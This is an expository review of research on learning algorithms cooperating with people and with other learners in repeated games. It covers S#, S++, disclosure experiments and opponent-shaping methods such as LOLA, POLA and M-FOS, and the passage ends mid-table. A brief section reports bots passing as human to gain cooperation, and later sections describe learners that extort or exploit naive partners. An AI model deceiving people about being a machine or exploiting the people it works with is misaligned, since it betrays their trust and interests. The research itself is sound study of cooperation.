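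The Alternator Game is a good test of messages because players have to coordinate to cooperate. With the payoffs listed in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018), they do best by taking turns receiving 100 while the other receives 40, for an average of 70 each. The player due to receive 40 could take 70 instead, which would cut the partner's payoff from 100 to 35. Both players therefore have to recognise the pattern and trust each other to keep to it.

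Across the three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both for pairs of people and for people paired with S#. They also helped players reach their first run of cooperation sooner. Two copies of S# with messages cooperated far more consistently than either kind of pair. Even without messages, two copies of S# cooperated about as often as two people with them.

After the games, participants rated their partner's intelligence, how clear its intentions were and how useful the messages had been. The researchers found no significant differences between S# and people in these ratings or in how often participants thought their partner was human, though a study of this size doesn't rule out modest differences. S# did send more insults and threats than people did, and less praise.

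These results cover a narrow range of messages and games. Crandall and colleagues limited the human players to the same 19 messages that S# could send, so S# never had to interpret an unfamiliar sentence. Together, the studies of people playing with S# used only five games, each with two players who knew all the payoffs. The published result for the Block Game, the most complex of the five, comes from the early version that couldn't respond to proposals, so it is unknown whether responding to them would have helped in that game.

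### Loyalty and kept promises

S# pairs did better than human pairs partly because they kept cooperating once they had started. S#'s satisficing rule meant that it rarely deviated after two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Many people did deviate at this point, and almost all of them got lower payoffs as a result.

People also broke their word more often than S#. A sizable share of the participants failed to do some of the things they had said they would. S# typically carries out its proposals because its messages describe the strategy it is already following, with no separate step for deciding whether to lie.

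Crandall and colleagues estimated how often pairs of people would have cooperated if everyone had been as loyal and honest as S#. The estimate was close to the rate for S# pairs. It assumes that nothing else in people's behaviour would have changed, but people who could rely on their partner might also have made different proposals.

*Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), a master's thesis supervised by Crandall, reports a similar pattern among people. The players with the highest payoffs opened with fair proposals and kept to them, while low scorers failed to carry out the proposals they made.

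### Does it matter how politely the algorithm talks?

S#'s vocabulary includes insults, so in 2018 Oudah and colleagues tested whether a politer version would do better. They kept the strategies fixed and changed only the wording. One version followed Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, praising the partner and avoiding criticism. After the partner defected, it might say, "what u did is totally understandable", and add that defecting wouldn't pay in the long run. A second version stated facts without emotion, a third insulted the partner, and a fourth sent no messages but still took the partner's proposals into account.

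Ninety-six people each played four games of 50 rounds, one with each style. They could write whatever they liked as long as they didn't discuss who they were. Half played S#, and the other half played a talking version of EEE, which chooses from a similar list of experts but is more lenient.

Both algorithms earned the least and got the least cooperation from their partners when they were silent. Even insults worked better than silence on these measures, although they did not make the algorithms more popular. The polite and factual styles did about equally well on every measure, so avoiding abuse seems to have mattered more than adding praise.

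S# also earned more than EEE whenever it talked. After a partner exploited it, S# defected immediately 76% of the time, compared with 27% for EEE. People could often exploit EEE without being punished, and they earned more with it than with S#. But when the algorithms used the polite or factual style, in which S# gave a civil explanation for retaliating, people rated S# as highly as EEE and were about as willing to play with it again.

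In a second experiment, 48 people played the complete, polite S# and three versions that could neither announce plans nor understand proposals. The complete version did best on every measure, while the polite version without these abilities did no better than a silent one. Because all three reduced versions lacked both abilities, the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The earlier robot study suggests that announcing plans helps even when the algorithm doesn't process people's messages.

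### Could a robot be a teammate?

A person may cooperate with a machine in a game and still not accept it as a teammate. Groom and Nass (2007), in *Can robots be teammates?*, challenge the assumption that robots will succeed as teammates if engineers give them enough autonomy and skill at coordination. They draw on research on human teams and don't propose or test a learning algorithm. They argue that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, roughly the understanding of a task and of one another that people on a team share. Robots may therefore prove untrustworthy, and Groom and Nass expect human teams to reject them. The article also offers benchmarks for judging teams of people and robots, and guidelines for other ways of organising such groups.

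In the S# studies, people cooperated with S# about as often as with each other, and S# usually did what it said it would. It has no humanlike mental model of its partner and no sense of self, both of which Groom and Nass consider necessary for trust. In these games, then, a machine could be reliable enough to cooperate with without having either.

The studies provide much less evidence about whether people reject machines as partners. Participants in the last study didn't know which partners were machines, so they couldn't reject one for being a machine. They also had to finish the game with the partner they were given. The players' interests partly conflicted, whereas teammates share a goal. Teammates may also have to rely on a robot's judgement in an unforeseen situation, which none of the games tested.

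In the robot study, people knew what their partner was, and most cooperated with the version of the robot that announced its plans. But they too played for their own points and couldn't choose another partner.

### What happens when people know

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of disclosure in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, 350 with another person and 348 with S++. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the others the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believe their partner is.

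People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with other people. These figures count only the participant's own moves, so they aren't comparable with the rate of under 30% for S++ and people in the first study, which counts rounds where both sides cooperated. For example, two players who each cooperated independently in 46% of rounds would both cooperate in only 21%.

The advantage of S++ grew during the game. Cooperation between people declined, while people who played with S++ kept cooperating at about the same rate. But participants cooperated less throughout if they believed that their partner was a bot, whether or not this was true. The difference wasn't significant in the first round but was by rounds 2 and 3, even among people whose partners had made the same moves.

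Telling people that they were playing a bot lowered their cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which cancelled the advantage of S++. For most of the game, people cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human. The two cooperation rates were level by the end only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

S++'s aspiration level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, and fell as its partners defected. It fell further when people knew they were playing a bot. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to look for mutual cooperation, so part of the gap may come from the algorithm's own response to its partners' distrust. An algorithm that kept offering cooperation for longer might lose less from disclosure, though people could also exploit it more.

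To remedy this, the researchers told another 190 participants before the game that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. The message made no noticeable difference.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask a particular partner for permission to pass as human, since asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance on a general policy about when such deception is acceptable. The researchers leave open whether any such policy could be justified.

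A later experiment using five games also found that people cooperated less and showed less trust when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other person's decisions, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026).

### Talking to a partner known to be a machine

The bots in the disclosure experiment couldn't send messages. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people chatted freely with GPT-5.2, knowing it was an AI. GPT-5.2 is a language model rather than an S++-type learner, but the experiment shows how people respond to messages from a partner they know is a machine.

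The 234 participants played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two cooperators earned 30 each and two defectors 17 each, while a lone defector earned 37 and its partner 0. Each game continued after every round with probability 0.8. These payoffs can sustain cooperation at any continuation probability of 0.35 or more, by the formula given earlier for permanent punishment, so the conditions favoured cooperation.

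| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | About 8 points lower than with the AI |

One conversation at the start of a game was enough to support cooperation between people and the AI. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, pairs of people cooperated more if they could keep talking during the game. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people had little to renegotiate with the AI, because it opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

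The 8-point advantage over a human partner had borderline statistical significance and was indistinguishable from zero in the last three games. The safer conclusion is that people who could chat cooperated with the AI at least as much as with another person. The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether chat removed a bias against machines or whether these participants had little bias to begin with.

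People did play differently with the two kinds of partner. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, used by an estimated 40% of participants. Against the AI, none appeared to use it, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are rough because, when both sides cooperate nearly all the time, a player who would have retaliated looks the same as one who wouldn't.

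Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time when the partner then defected. S# has an advantage here because the strategy that produces its threats also does the punishing.

### When people can leave

In most of these experiments, people could not avoid a partner they disliked. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) reports three studies with 501 participants in total, the last of which added that option. Participants played Coins, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player, with agents that had learned the game through reinforcement learning.

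The researchers trained some agents to pursue only their own reward and others to also consider the other player's reward. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones. After playing, people rated how warm and how competent the agent seemed. They rated the agents that considered the other player's reward as much warmer, and the agents without random moves as more competent.

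In the last study, 301 people each played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of its warmth and competence predicted this choice better than the score did. A self-interested learner that does well by demanding more than an equal share could therefore lose partners who are free to leave, and its payoffs in games of fixed length would not show this.

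## Anticipating how a partner will update

S++ finds out how a partner responds to an offer by making the offer and waiting. If the partner is a learning algorithm, a player may be able to predict how the partner's policy will change and choose its own play accordingly. Researchers usually call this opponent shaping, even when the player wants to cooperate with the "opponent".

A naive learner does not account for how its partner will update. LOLA calculates this update from the partner's learning rule, while an earlier algorithm, StrOPM, estimates it from the partner's behaviour.

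### A forecast from past moves

*Learning from induced changes in opponent (re)actions in multi-agent games* ('t Hoen, Bohte and La Poutré, 2005) introduced StrOPM, short for Strategic Opponent Policy Modeling. The learner estimates how often the partner cooperates after each of the four possible pairs of moves in the previous round. It compares each estimate with the one from ten rounds earlier and extends the trend. If the partner's cooperation after one of these pairs has dropped from 60% to 50% over those ten rounds, the forecast for the next round is 49%. The learner then looks four rounds ahead and shifts its policy towards the action with the best forecast.

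The researchers tested StrOPM in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 0.35 for mutual cooperation and 0.1 for mutual defection. Two StrOPM learners ended up playing tit-for-tat and cooperating almost all the time. When the researchers switched off only the forecast, the learners ended in mutual defection, so the forecast was responsible for the cooperation.

StrOPM did less well with M-Qubed. StrOPM learned faster and exploited M-Qubed at first, but later the two often took turns defecting, averaging 0.25. 't Hoen and colleagues suspect that M-Qubed switches between its rules too abruptly for a straight-line forecast to work. They also designed a game in which alternating is the best plan and earns 0.45 a round. Two copies of M-Qubed usually repeated one action and earned 0.4, while two StrOPM learners often learned to alternate.

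StrOPM needs to observe only the partner's moves and its own payoffs. But a trend in the partner's play doesn't show why the partner is changing, so the learner can mistake a change that would have happened anyway for a response to its own moves.

### The extra term in LOLA

LOLA replaces the trend with a calculation. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) again be the two players' expected total payoffs, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that make up their policies. A naive partner with step size η changes its policy by

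Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ in θ₂).

Where a naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), a LOLA learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the partner's next step. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × (slope of V₁ in θ₂).

The added part is the partner's step multiplied by what each unit of that step is worth to the learner. The step depends on θ₁, because the learner's policy determines what the partner gains by changing. The slope that a LOLA learner follows therefore has an extra term:

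LOLA adjusts a learner's gradient to account for how its own parameters affect its partner's next update. The learner follows the slope (slope of V₁ in θ₁) + η × (slope of V₁ in θ₂) × (change in the partner's slope per unit of θ₁), where V₁ is the learner's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the learner's and partner's parameters, η is the partner's step size, and the partner's slope is the slope of the partner's own expected return in θ₂. The first term is the ordinary gradient, and the second is the effect on the learner's return of changing the partner's update.

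The extra term is η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, with matrix products if the policies have several parameters. It is large when the partner's policy strongly affects the learner's payoff and the learner's policy strongly affects the direction of the partner's update.

Foerster and colleagues omit one term of the full derivative to concentrate on the shaping effect, though later versions restored it. The term comes from differentiating the benefit of the partner's step to the learner, which also depends on θ₁.

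### A worked example

Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. The learner cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the previous round and with probability q if it defected. The partner ignores the past and cooperates at rate x. The learner then cooperates at the rate px + q(1 − x), so the average payoffs per round are

V₁ = 3x − px − q(1 − x)

V₂ = 3px + 3q(1 − x) − x.

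Let p, q and x all start at 0.5, so the learner doesn't yet reciprocate. The ordinary slope of V₁ in p is −x = −0.5, so a naive learner would lower p.

To find the shaping term, we need to know how much the learner gains when x rises and how p affects the partner's slope. Each unit of x is worth 3 − p + q = 3 to the learner. The partner's slope is 3(p − q) − 1, so each unit of p raises it by 3. The shaping term is 3 × 3 × η = 9η, and the LOLA slope on p is

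−0.5 + 9η.

The learner raises p only if the partner's step size η exceeds 0.5/9, or about 0.056. For q, the ordinary slope is also −0.5, but the shaping term is −9η, because cooperating after a defection makes defection more attractive to the partner. So q falls at any step size. Including the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped changes the 9 to 10 and lowers the minimum step size to 0.05.

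The threshold exists because LOLA counts only the effect of the partner's next learning step. Teaching a slow learner to cooperate might increase LOLA's reward over a hundred steps, but LOLA would not count that gain. M-FOS and DUOS, two methods in the next section, learn to influence a partner over many games.

If both players have a step size of 0.1, the gap between p and q, which measures reciprocity, grows from 0 to 0.18 after one update and to 0.37 after two. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, the partner gains by cooperating more once this gap exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/3 here. By then x has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.35, and it starts to rise with the next update.

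The same calculation can lead a LOLA learner to exploit its partner. Suppose both cooperate fully, with p = 1, q = 0 and x = 1. Lowering p would save the learner 1 per unit. Each unit of x is worth only 2 to the learner, because it returns every act of cooperation, so the shaping term is 6η. At η = 0.1, the slope on p is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the learner starts to give back less than it receives. It keeps p at 1 only if η exceeds 1/6.

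### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while a lone cooperator gets −3. Naive learners mostly defected and averaged −1.98 a round. LOLA learners averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation, and by the researchers' measure they played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. They still averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate the slopes from sampled games instead of following exact ones.

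In another experiment, the researchers paired different kinds of learners. The table shows the average payoff of the player named on the left.

| Player | With a naive learner | With a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA learner | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA learner | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA earned the most against either partner, so a self-interested player would choose it from these three rules. With a naive partner, LOLA earned more than its partner, as the worked example suggests it might, though the naive learner also did better than under mutual defection.

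Second-order LOLA predicts the partner's next update by assuming the partner uses ordinary LOLA. It earned less than ordinary LOLA even when that assumption was correct. This comparison covers only gradient-based learners, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether a player that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

Shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. In Matching Pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so they can't both gain by cooperating. LOLA learners almost always settled on choosing heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium, whereas naive learners failed to settle.

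The researchers also tested their learners on Lerer and Peysakhovich's game Coins, which they call the Coin Game. Each policy was a neural network, so the learners had to estimate their slopes from sampled games. Naive learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA learners took were their own colour. These results are unreliable. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, report that bugs in the original game code make them impossible to reproduce.

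In these tests each learner could read the numbers inside its partner's policy. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which the learner fits a model of its partner to the moves it observes and uses that model in the calculation. With this version, the share of coins in the learner's own colour fell to about 60%. One difficulty is that many different sets of numbers in a neural network produce the same behaviour, so a learner can't recover its partner's numbers by watching it play.

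### When both players push

A LOLA learner expects its partner to adjust, which can go wrong if the partner expects the same. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show this with two people on a tandem who face in opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each wants to keep its own cost low:

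cost₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

cost₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The squared term penalises the players for working against each other, and the other term reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Naive learners stop changing when x + y = 1, where their losses add up to zero. A LOLA learner pushes harder because it predicts that the other will then learn to push less. Both do this and neither gives way, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behaviour. With a step size of 0.1, they can settle only where x + y = 4/3. Their losses then average 4/9, and both players end up worse off than if neither had tried to shape the other.

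An older method, LookAhead, avoids the problem. It also predicts the partner's next step, but treats that step as something the learner can't influence. It therefore has no shaping term and keeps only the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped. In the worked example, its slope on p is −0.5 + η, so p falls unless the partner's step size exceeds 0.5. LookAhead learners mostly defected in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so predicting the partner's next step isn't enough if the learner ignores its own influence on that step.

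Letcher and colleagues combined the two methods in Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS. It adds a weighted shaping term to the LookAhead step and recalculates the weight, which lies between 0 and 1, at every update. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead step, SOS lowers the weight enough to keep the combined step from reversing direction. SOS also lowers the weight when the ordinary slopes are close to zero, so shaping fades out near a point where naive learners would stop.

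With these rules and a small enough step size, SOS provably converges if it starts close enough to a stable fixed point. This is roughly a point where each player's ordinary slope is zero and small disturbances don't drive the players away. LOLA has no such guarantee. In 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss down to 0, while LOLA's stayed at 4/9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA.

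Even with this guarantee, SOS may reach a poor outcome, because some fixed points are poor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers let shaping fade only when the slopes were very small, so that the learners wouldn't settle at a poor point too early.

### Making the two predictions agree

When two LOLA learners play each other, each wrongly predicts that the other will take a naive step. Earlier work had suggested that this inconsistency caused LOLA's trouble in the tandem game. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea by making each learner's prediction match its partner's actual step.

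An obvious approach is to keep raising the order, so that second-order LOLA expects a LOLA partner, third-order LOLA expects a second-order partner, and so on. If the steps converge as the order grows, each player predicts the other correctly in the limit, but they may not converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, starting from x + y = 1, a naive learner stays where it is, a LOLA learner raises its force by 4, a second-order learner by 12 and a third-order learner by 28.

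COLA, or Consistent LOLA, searches directly for a matching pair of update rules. Each rule is a neural network that takes both players' current policies and outputs one player's next step. For many randomly chosen pairs of policies, the training program compares the first network's output with the step a shaper should take if its partner followed the second network. It does the same with the roles reversed, then adjusts both networks to reduce the mismatch. After training, the players use the networks to update their policies in the game.

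COLA made learning steadier but didn't remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that even perfectly consistent rules can push players away from the stable fixed points of the tandem game, so wrong predictions are not the root cause. COLA did converge at larger step sizes than LOLA. In Chicken, COLA learned to yield at large step sizes, while SOS and the original first-order LOLA crashed. But LOLA also yielded when it used its exact payoff after the partner's predicted step instead of the first-order approximation, so better predictions of the partner may not explain why COLA yielded.

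Step size also mattered a great deal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. At an assumed partner step size of 0.03, every method that Willi and colleagues compared learned to defect. At 1.0, COLA reached almost the highest possible total payoff with a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat. This fits the worked example, in which the gain from shaping outweighs the immediate loss from cooperating only above a certain step size, although the exact threshold depends on the game and on how the players store their policies. COLA's networks matched each other less well in this game than in the others.

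A similar pattern appeared in a one-round bargaining game. The first player either splits $10 equally or keeps $8, and the second player can reject the unequal split, leaving both with nothing. At small step sizes, all methods ended with the unequal split. At a large step size, only COLA consistently reached the equal split.

### The same policy in different numbers

LOLA's step also depends on how a program stores a policy. In the worked example, the partner stored its cooperation rate x directly. Many programs store the log-odds instead, because any number then corresponds to a valid probability. Near x = 0.5, a small change in the log-odds changes x by a quarter as much. This factor of a quarter enters the calculation twice, in the partner's slope and in the effect of its step, so the shaping term shrinks from 9η to 9η/16. As a result, p rises only if η exceeds about 0.89, compared with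 0.056 before, even though the partner's starting behaviour is the same.

Here the designer could simply choose a larger step size. But in a neural network, changing one number can alter the policy in several situations at once, so a different step size may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the one-round-memory Prisoner's Dilemma. They stored the policy as a table with one number per situation, as a neural network, and as a table whose numbers they had mixed together by a reversible formula, and they tuned LOLA's step sizes for each version. The mixed table can represent every policy that the plain table can.

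The researchers also tested their own method, POLA (proximal LOLA). The table shows how often the learners cooperated in each situation after training, averaged over 20 runs. The payoffs were equivalent to those Foerster and colleagues used.

| Method and policy | After both cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After only the learner cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
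| LOLA, plain table | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LOLA, neural network | 41% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| POLA, plain table | 100% | 96% | 8% | 13% |
| POLA, neural network | 99% | 85% | 45% | 2% |
| POLA, mixed table | 100% | 99% | 30% | 18% |

LOLA learned perfect tit-for-tat with the plain table, but with the mixed table it cooperated only after the partner had taken advantage of it, which is close to the opposite of reciprocity. POLA learned to reciprocate in all three versions, though with the neural network it still cooperated after nearly half of the partner's lone defections.

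POLA differs from LOLA in how it limits the size of a step. A LOLA step limits how far the stored numbers move, whereas POLA limits how much the behaviour changes. It looks for the new policy that maximises

V₁(new policy, partner's response to it) − β × (difference between the old and new policies).

The difference is between the probabilities of the actions in each situation, and β sets its weight. POLA predicts the partner's response by solving the same kind of problem from the partner's side. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if each problem has a single best solution, policies that behave alike still behave alike after the update, however the players store them. This is especially useful for a learner that has to model its partner, because it can store the model in any form.

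Solving these problems exactly is usually impractical, so the researchers approximate the solution with many small steps. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played by neural networks that could remember the whole game, POLA learners cooperated with each other almost all the time and defected against a permanent defector, while LOLA learners often ended up defecting. POLA also did better than LOLA in a corrected version of the Coin Game. It still learned to reciprocate there when it had to model its partner, though slightly less well.

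POLA requires a huge amount of simulated play. With the settings used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one complete update takes 200 small steps, each with three batches of 2,000 simulated games, for a total of 1.2 million games of 50 rounds each. The version that models its partner also needs to observe 400,000 games between updates to keep the model accurate, which is more than any person would play.

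### Shaping through estimated values

LOLA and the three repairs all calculate how the partner's policy will change. LOQA and Advantage Alignment use a simpler prediction, assuming that the partner will choose an action more often the more reward it expects from that action. A learner can then influence the partner by changing what those actions are worth to the partner, without simulating its next update. LOQA, unlike Advantage Alignment, is limited to games with a fixed list of separate actions.

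Advantage Alignment changes a quantity that many policy-gradient learners already use. The advantage of a set of moves is the total payoff a player expects after those moves, minus what it expected before anyone moved. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified advantage that replaces it. For two players, with A₁ and A₂ as the learner's and the partner's advantages in round t, it is

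A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + β × d × [d × A₁(t − 1) + d² × A₁(t − 2) + …] × A₂(t).

The learner adds a bonus to its ordinary advantage. The bonus is the learner's own discounted advantage from past rounds, multiplied by the partner's advantage in the current round. The discount factor is d, and β sets the strength of shaping. With more than two players, the learner adds one such bonus for each of the others.

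The learner returns good treatment and punishes bad treatment. If recent rounds went well for the learner, the sum in brackets is positive, and moves that benefit the partner earn a bonus. If they went badly, the sum is negative, so moves that benefit the partner incur a penalty and moves that hurt it earn a bonus.

The worked example shows how this leads to reciprocity. At p = q = x = 0.5, an act of cooperation has an advantage of −0.5 for the player who makes it and 1.5 for the other. Suppose the partner has just cooperated, earlier rounds were average, d = 0.9 and β = 1. The bonus for cooperating is then 0.9 × (0.9 × 1.5) × 1.5 ≈ 1.8, so the modified advantage of cooperating is about 1.3, and the learner raises p. If the partner has just defected, the bonus is −1.8 and the total about −2.3, so the learner lowers q. LOLA changes p and q in the same directions. Here too, β must exceed a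 threshold, about 0.27, for p to rise.

The Advantage Alignment formula includes the partner's payoff, but the weight on it becomes negative after the partner treats the learner badly, so a permanent defector can't count on continued cooperation. When a designer instead adds the partner's payoff to the learner's reward, it has the same positive weight whatever the partner does. According to Duque and colleagues, the formula follows from the learner trying to raise its own payoff by influencing what the partner's actions are worth.

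The bonus is the same whether the partner gave the learner its gains or the learner took them by defecting. The formula therefore also encourages the learner to benefit its partner after a successful defection.

The formula changes only the advantage, so a designer can add it to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. The combined method works with continuous actions, incomplete information and more than two players, and Duque and colleagues use it in a simulated investment market. They consider LOLA and M-FOS hard to scale beyond simple games.

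*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further approaches. Reciprocator gives the learner a reward tied to the partner's returns. Best Response Shaping trains the learner against an approximation of the partner's best response, so it can learn which behaviour brings a good response from a partner that adapts fully.

### What the learner must know

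These methods differ in how much information about the partner they need.

| Method | What the learner must know about its partner |
|---|---|
| StrOPM | Its moves |
| LOLA | Its policy parameters or a model fitted to its moves, its payoffs and how it learns |
| SOS | Its policy parameters, its payoffs and how it learns |
| COLA | Its policy parameters and payoffs, with a partner that uses the matching update rule |
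| POLA | Its policy or a model fitted to its moves, its payoffs and how it learns |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Estimates of what its actions are worth to it |
| Reciprocator | Its returns |
| Best Response Shaping | Enough about its payoffs to approximate its best response |

All of these methods except StrOPM need to know more than the partner's moves. A developer who trains both players in one simulator can supply everything in the table, and most of the results above come from this setting. A learner that meets a stranger has to guess the stranger's payoffs and, if it uses a method from the LOLA family, the stranger's learning rule and step size. In the worked example, a learner lowers p if it estimates the partner's step size as 0.04, but raises p if it estimates 0.07.

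S++ uses the partner's payoffs mainly to prepare its strategies before play begins, whereas, according to Lee and colleagues, LOLA and later shaping methods need information about the partner for every update.

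## Learning over many episodes to influence a partner

A LOLA learner considers only its partner's next update. A player can also consider the gains from later updates by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, which researchers call the meta-game.

### One match as one step

In the meta-game, a single step is a whole match, meaning all the rounds that the players play between two of the partner's updates. The player chooses a policy for the match, and its reward for the step is its payoff in that match. The partner then updates its own policy, and the next match begins. A series of matches with the same partner, starting before that partner has learned anything, is a lifetime. The player tries to maximise its total over the lifetime:

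V₁ in match 1 + V₁ in match 2 + … + V₁ in the last match.

The previous section's worked example shows how learning over many episodes differs from looking one step ahead. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The learner cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. The partner's rate of cooperation, x, starts at 0.5 and changes after each match by the partner's step size times 3(p − q) − 1. When that step size is 0.04, a LOLA learner lowers p, even though teaching the partner to cooperate would raise the learner's payoff in later matches.

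We can compare two fixed policies over 100 matches, counting the average payoff per round as the payoff of a match. A player who always defects earns 3x, which is 1.5 in the first match. But x falls by 0.04 after every match and reaches 0 after 13, so the player's total is about 10. A player who uses tit-for-tat earns 2x, which is 1 in the first match. Its partner's x rises by 0.08 after every match and reaches 1 after seven, so the total is about 196. Tit-for-tat has the higher running total from the fifth match on.

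The player can do better than tit-for-tat by lowering p to 0.34 once x has reached 1. The partner still gains slightly from cooperating, because 3 × 0.34 − 1 = 0.02, so x stays at 1. The player then earns 2.66 a match and the partner 0.02, compared with 2 each under tit-for-tat. The player's lifetime total rises to about 258. Game theorists call such a policy extortion. The partner's best reply is to cooperate fully, but the player keeps nearly all of the gain.

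A naive partner can end up with even less than its maximin value, which in this game is the 0 it could guarantee itself by never cooperating. Suppose the player repeatedly defects for two matches and then plays tit-for-tat for one. The partner's x falls from 1 to 0.92 and returns to 1, and the player averages 2.57 while the partner averages −0.04. The partner keeps returning to cooperation because each update responds to the policy the player has just used, which the player may change by the next match.

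### M-FOS: exploiting partners that learn

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues trained a neural network, M-FOS, to play the meta-game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the network takes both players' latest policies as input and outputs its policy for the next match. The researchers trained it by trial and error over lifetimes of 100 matches, using two general-purpose methods: PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful networks and varies them at random. Neither method requires a formula for the partner's update, so M-FOS can be trained even when the partner's learning rule is unknown.

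The table gives average payoffs per round in the version of the game that Foerster and colleagues used. In each round, two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3.

| Partner | M-FOS earned | The partner earned |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS learner | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner and LOLA both did worse than under permanent mutual defection. Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the partner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection, much like the three-match cycle above. Lu and colleagues also tried a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and play almost the best reply to it, so switching no longer took the partner by surprise. Against this partner, M-FOS settled on steady extortion and averaged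 −0.71.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against LOLA with a genetic algorithm and with PPO, and reported the better result. The genetic algorithm found the exploitative policy. With PPO, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. The same objective and partner can therefore lead to exploitation or to a fair outcome, depending on which solution training finds.

In Chicken, the outcome depended on which learner committed first. After a single update, LOLA usually did not yield, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, gave way and earned −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS also learned its first policy, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. A crash gives each player −100, and two LOLA learners crashed so often that they averaged −85.96.

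A network can't take a partner's whole policy as input when that policy is a large neural network. For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues therefore built M-FOS from two networks. One takes a record of the previous match and outputs a short list of numbers, and the other plays the next match with those numbers as an extra input. With a partner that learned by PPO, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the partner scored −24.62. Two M-FOS learners scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two PPO learners.

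### What a shaper has to remember

A player that can't read its partner's policy has to infer from experience how the partner is changing. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memory. History covers the earlier rounds of the current match, and a player needs it to reward or punish a particular move. Context covers earlier matches and shows how the partner has been learning.

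Their own method, SHAPER, uses one recurrent network, which has an internal memory that it updates every round. The program clears this memory only at the end of a lifetime, so the network can use both history and context. By contrast, the player in *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Koster and colleagues, 2022) has no internal memory and keeps one policy for the whole lifetime, so it can react only to what it currently observes, such as the moves in the last round.

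Khan and colleagues trained all three methods against naive learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as above.

| Method | What it remembers of the current match | What it remembers of earlier matches | It earned | The partner earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Good Shepherd | The last round | Nothing | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| M-FOS | All rounds so far | The previous match | −0.6 | −2.3 |
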